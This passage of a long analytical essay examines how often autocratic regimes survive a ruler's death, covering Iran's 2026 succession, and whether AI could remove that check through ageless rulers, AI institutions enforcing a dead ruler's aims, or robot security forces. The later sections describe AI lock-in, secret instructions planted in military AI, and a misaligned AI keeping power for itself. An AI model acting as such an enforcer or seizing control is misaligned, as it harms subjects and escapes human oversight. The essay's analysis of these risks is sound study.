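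The 45% survival rate covers rulers removed by revolts, coups and civil wars as well as those who died, so it isn't directly comparable with the 87% for natural deaths in the 2016 count. Deaths made up 31% of the exits in this group. If regimes also survived 87% of these deaths, they would account for about 27 of the 45 percentage points (0.31 × 0.87). The other 18 points would come from the 69% of rulers who left in other ways, so only about a quarter of their regimes would have survived. This calculation is rough because it combines two periods, but it suggests that deaths raised the average.

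Repression tends to ease within five years of a long-serving ruler's exit, especially if the ruler was personalist. The best-known example followed Joseph Stalin's natural death in March 1953. Within weeks, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech to a Communist Party congress. The men who led this thaw had all served Stalin. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and Leonid Brezhnev reversed much of the liberalization. Stalin's death ended many of his policies, but the party ruled for another 38 years, until 1991.

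Kendall-Taylor and Frantz warn that the easing of repression may only be a return to normal. Repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign, and it rose most under rulers who went on to die in office. Islam Karimov, for example, used violence against protesters in the Uzbek city of Andijan in 2005, and Conté's forces killed at least 30 people in Guinea in 2007. A crackdown caused by a temporary crisis might have eased even if the ruler had stayed. But if an ageing ruler cracked down because he had few other ways left to keep control, his death made the difference. Comparing these countries with equally repressive ones whose rulers stayed would help separate the two explanations.

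A death should change policy most where the ruler imposed his own preferences on his colleagues. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expect Russia to keep seeking great-power status if Vladimir Putin dies in office, because much of the elite shares that aim. They think a successor might be more flexible over Ukraine in return for sanctions relief.

### Iran since February 2026

On 28 February 2026, a US-Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, who had been Iran's Supreme Leader since 1989. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the Supreme Leader, chose his son Mojtaba about a week later. The Islamic Republic was still in place in early December.

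The strike injured Mojtaba Khamenei, and he has not appeared in public since. Azizi (2026) reports in *Tehran Games* that he communicates in writing or through deputies, but judges that he is consolidating power. In August Mojtaba put Mohsen Rezaei in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei commanded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. Other veteran commanders also took key posts that month, as Stephen N R reported in *How Mojtaba Khamenei reshuffled his hardline team for long war*.

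It is less clear whether the commanders work for the new leader or direct him. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, cites former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who believe the Guards may now dominate important decisions. Israel is at war with Iran, so the view of these sources should be treated with some caution. Al Nuaimi (2026), in *Iran’s next opposition will come from inside its shrinking regime*, argues that the Guards are redefining who belongs to the inner circle.

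Under the coding rules that Geddes and colleagues use, this is still the same regime, because a cleric holds the top office under the existing rules. It would count as a new regime if the commanders began choosing leaders from their own ranks, even if the country kept its name and constitution. Foreign policy has not obviously softened either. On 30 November, Rezaei told CNN that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven Iranian conditions.

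The regime's survival so far is weak evidence about what happens when a dictator dies naturally. Iran's enemies chose when to kill Khamenei and did so as part of a wider attack. Unlike a natural death, a foreign attack gives insiders a strong reason to unite and gives generals a claim to more power. Nobody can separate the effect of losing Khamenei from the effect of the war. The case does resemble a natural death in one way, because Khamenei was 86 and the elite had had years to think about a successor.

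Nine months is also too short for a comparison with the 2016 count, which required a regime to last into the year after the death. Even if Iran's regime lasts that long, one more survival would hardly change the odds, because it would be likely if 87% of regimes survive a ruler's death and would still happen half the time if only 50% did. Iran's succession in 1989 is a better guide, because Ruhollah Khomeini died of natural causes and the regime has lasted 37 years since.

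## Whether AI that keeps rulers in power would remove a real check

In the interview *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Robert Wiblin raised the worry about undying dictators with Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Wiblin said that authoritarian governments have very often ended when the leader died, because the reshuffle that follows gives democracy an opening. If Kim Jong-un could live more or less forever, he said, North Korea's prospects would be much worse, since "he'll just be able to remain in power almost indefinitely".

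Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar case in *Against immortality?* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. "A lot of repressive dictators die of natural causes," he wrote, and if they had been immortal, one of them would have been more likely to conquer the world and keep control of it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls death "a natural brake on the persistence of any particular set of values".

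A ruler's control could outlast a normal lifespan in two ways. He might stop ageing, perhaps because AI had sped up medical research, though he would still need people to obey him and an assassin could still kill him. Or he might die and leave AI systems running the state for his purposes, in which case the state might need no human supporters and his death might change nothing.

MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. They would have both outlived him and replaced the men who might have overthrown him.

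### A ruler who does not age

Some dictators have already tried to live longer. Kim Il-sung, who founded North Korea, received blood transfusions from young people. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions in public money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

Sandberg answered Wiblin with an estimate from databases of political leaders, which he had used to model how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power. He found that authoritarian leaders who didn't age would stay in office about four years longer on average, an increase of about a third over the current average of about 12 years. Few dictators die at home in bed, he said, and most fall to the ambitious people around them.

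He used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying how long things last. In its simplest form, the hazard for a ruler who has been in office for t years is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × age)

Here h₀(t) is the part of the risk that depends on time in office, and β measures how much age adds. A researcher can represent an ageless ruler by holding age fixed while t keeps rising. Sandberg found that the risk starts high, because a new dictator has many enemies, and falls as he gets rid of them. Later it slowly rises again, partly because he is ageing.

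Sandberg described this exercise as "playing around", and it relies on data from a world in which everyone expects the ruler to die. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory implies that if a ruler stopped ageing, his supporters would stay loyal for longer, because he could go on rewarding them. But an heir would have no inheritance to wait for, and opponents who had been waiting for the ruler to die would have more reason to rebel. The four-year estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

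### How much depends on the risk of overthrow

A made-up example shows why removing death as a limit could make so little difference to most rulers and so much to a few. Suppose a ruler faces the same risk of overthrow, r, every year. If nothing else can remove him, his chance of lasting a century is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ and his average reign is 1/r years. If he is certain to die after 30 years in office unless he is overthrown first, his average reign is (1 − (1 − r)³⁰)/r years.

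| Yearly risk of overthrow | Chance that an ageless ruler lasts 100 years | Average reign if he dies after 30 years | Average reign if he never ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 16 years | 20 years |
| 0.5% | 61% | 28 years | 200 years |

If a ruler has a 5% chance of being overthrown each year, ending ageing adds about four years to the average reign. If that chance falls to 0.5%, ending ageing adds about 172 years. Longevity therefore matters most if AI also makes rulers much harder to overthrow. The inputs here are invented, so the match between the four-year figure and Sandberg's estimate is partly luck.

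The same arithmetic helps explain a disagreement between Sandberg and the economist Bryan Caplan. According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan thought there was an 80% chance that Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018 if his attempts to become immortal had succeeded. Stalin died in 1953, so Caplan's figure implies a risk of overthrow of only about 0.3% a year. If the risk had been 5% a year, Stalin's chance of still ruling in 2018 would have been less than 4%. Caplan may have been right that Stalin was unusually secure, but his estimate is a poor guide to the typical dictator.

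Dictators may already have become harder to remove, which Nyrup considers one reason their average age has risen. He argues that democratic institutions replace leaders regularly, which has kept those leaders' average age from rising in the same way. Sandberg suggested term limits for people who never give up their jobs, but a dictator can usually ignore or abolish such limits.

It is less clear that the harms Nyrup links to older dictators, such as slower growth, would get worse under ageless ones. *No Country for Old Men*, by Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, presents a model in which growth falls when a dictator expects less time in power, whether because of death or losing office, and reports supporting data on actual dictators. If this is right, a ruler who expected to govern for centuries would have more reason to invest in the economy. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found unusually high growth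 in the year a leader died of chronic illness. Neither study observed a ruler who expected to live for ever. Growth under such a ruler could also pay for more effective repression.

### The ruler whom averages hide

When a reader of *Against immortality?* pointed out Sandberg's argument, Cotton-Barratt replied that he found the data "somewhat reassuring, but only somewhat". He cared less about the average dictator than about the few who might keep power for a very long time. If 2% of dictators could work out how to hold their countries for more than 1,000 years, he doubted that the historical data were rich enough to reveal them.

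This is a good objection, because a ruler who could have held power for 1,000 years but died at 80 looks the same in the data as any other ruler who died in office. Two percent of the world's 55 dictators in 2016 would be about one person. If each new ruler of an autocracy had a 2% chance of being able to hold power that long, the country would have about an even chance of getting such a ruler within 35 rulers, and he would then stay in power.

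The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has shown that such rulers exist. But old age threatens entrenched rulers more than dictators in general, since half of the exits among long-serving personalist rulers aged 65 or over were deaths in office.

A ruler wouldn't need to be so secure from the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can expect to last ten years uses them to make itself safe for another 20, then uses those to prepare for another 40. If the yearly risk of overthrow started at 5% but halved every decade, an ageless ruler would have about a 36% chance of lasting a century. The chance of never losing power would be almost the same, because most of the risk would fall in the first few decades.

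A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post disputed that time would favour a dictator, arguing that longer lives would also help the many talented people who oppose him, and that they would outnumber him and have more resources. Cotton-Barratt accepted that these opponents would also live longer, but feared that dictators would direct violence at the people they saw as threats.

According to The New Atlantis, the biologist Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of life extension, isn't worried about immortal tyrants. He argues that people could still kill them and that the spread of democracy would keep most of them from power. The magazine counters that tyrants already take their security seriously. Most of the serious assassination attempts that Jones and Olken studied also failed.

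### An institution that carries on his aims

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most detailed account of how AI could carry on a ruler's aims in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They mainly argue that people could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years.

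Such an institution would first need a precise record of those values. A written constitution leaves gaps, and once its writers die, nobody can ask them about new problems. Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing a whole mind instead, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases.

Copying would protect the record from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a separate 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep copies in different places in case an earthquake or a bomb destroyed one site.

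The institution would also avoid the usual succession problem, because AI systems don't age and nobody would have to choose a new leader. But a perfect record doesn't guarantee that the working systems will keep following it, because an AI that runs a country has to go on learning, and what it learns could change its aims.

To prevent this drift, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision and giving it only the information it needs to judge the case. The institution could brief several copies differently and have them debate the answer, so that no single briefing decided it. It could regularly reset the AI systems that do routine work, and have other systems supervise those that need long experience. A majority vote among many systems would cancel out random changes in their values. As a last resort, the institution could ban lines of thought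 that might change its values, or even halt technological progress.

MacAskill compares using fresh copies to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it. For a dictatorship, the equivalent would be a police force that could ask the dead ruler for orders.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue mainly that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They acknowledge that their plan depends on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which was unsolved when they wrote. A dictator who handed his state to a badly aligned AI would lose power, but his subjects might not be any freer, because the AI could keep power for its own aims.

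The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values during their lives. Software can last indefinitely, but its values often change and it gradually stops working well.

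Hanson's examples are strong evidence that long-lived things don't automatically keep their values, but weaker evidence that an institution built to prevent change would fail, since few firms try to preserve their founders' views forever. His point about software is harder to answer, because an old program with no errors can still become useless when the systems around it change. Similarly, a fresh copy of a ruler's AI would have to learn about a world the ruler never saw, and whoever briefed it could influence its decision. Briefing several copies differently might solve this, but nobody has tested the method over decades.

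Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't let anyone take over the world, because immortal beings can compete with one another. He thinks MacAskill's prediction depends on an AI quickly becoming far more capable than everyone else, which he considers unlikely. This objection matters less for the subjects of a single dictator, who could suffer for centuries even if he ruled no one else. But a state that refuses to change risks falling behind its rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

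80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator might solve the succession problem through life extension or AI institutions. It estimates the chance of a totalitarian regime lasting many centuries or longer at below 1%, based on a highly simplified calculation. Such a regime would have to come to power, dominate much of the world and then remove every source of change.

### What a death has actually checked

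Wiblin's version of the claim fits the historical evidence poorly. In the 2016 count, 87% of regimes were still intact the year after a ruler's natural death, and democracy rarely followed. North Korea is an especially poor example for the claim, because the Kim family has stayed in power through the deaths of Kim Il-sung in 1994 and his son Kim Jong-il in 2011. If Kim Jong-un never died, North Koreans would lose an opportunity for change, but neither of the earlier deaths freed them.

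The evidence better supports the claim that a ruler's death ends that ruler's policies. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. The same party stayed in power in both countries. Jones and Olken's finding that growth shifts after autocrats' deaths also suggests that new rulers govern differently, although growth is only an indirect sign of what they value.

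MacAskill is concerned with value lock-in, in which one set of values keeps control for a very long time and nothing can dislodge it. He considers this much more important than whether a particular person or regime survives. Policy change after a ruler's death is therefore more relevant to his concern than regime survival is. By that standard, Mao's death in 1976 was a check, even though a count of surviving regimes records no change. An ageless Mao might have prevented Deng's reforms, and an AI built to enforce Mao's aims might have done so even after he died.

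A new ruler can also be worse than the old one. De Grey argues that a single immortal tyrant might do less harm than a series of tyrants, each worse than the last. Jones and Olken's results partly support him, since growth rose after some autocrats' deaths and fell after others. But replacement helps most when the current ruler is exceptionally cruel, because even an ordinary dictator would then be an improvement, as Stalin's successors were.

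An ageless ruler might also change his mind, but repression has tended to rise towards the end of long reigns, so there is little reason to count on him becoming milder. An AI that enforced his original instructions might keep his rule from softening even if he did change his mind.

### When nobody is left to choose a successor

Regimes usually survive a ruler's death because the officials and officers around him share an interest in agreeing on a successor. AI could remove that mechanism by replacing those people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a dictator who builds a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots, and so no longer needs human soldiers to put down an uprising.

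*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automation would weaken two limits on a government that relies on human soldiers and police. The government can't mistreat them or their families too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. AI surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grow. These changes could move a ruler from the top row of the table towards the bottom one.

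The 87% survival rate is weak evidence about such a state. If AI kept enforcing a dead ruler's aims, there would be no vacancy for insiders to fill. But if the robots obeyed only the ruler, his death could be more dangerous to the regime than the deaths in the 2016 count. He would have good reason not to share control with an heir, who could immediately use the robots against him. His death might then leave the army with no accepted commander and no group of officers strong enough to appoint one. The closest historical comparison is probably the personalist regimes in the 2016 count, which collapsed more often than others.

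Automation could also create new ways to overthrow a living ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders could plant secret instructions in military AI, and that foreign states could seize control of it through cyberattacks. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous AI agents feel no loyalty to a regime, can act against it from outside its borders, and aren't deterred by punishment as people are. Such agents are a serious threat to a ruler who can't control the AI systems that reach his country, but a much smaller one if his own systems are reliable and can keep the others out.

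Until such systems can build and maintain themselves, the ruler would still depend on the people who run them. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, needing so few supporters should help him, because a few engineers would be cheap to reward. But with access to the whole army, any one of them might be able to carry out a coup that once needed many officers.
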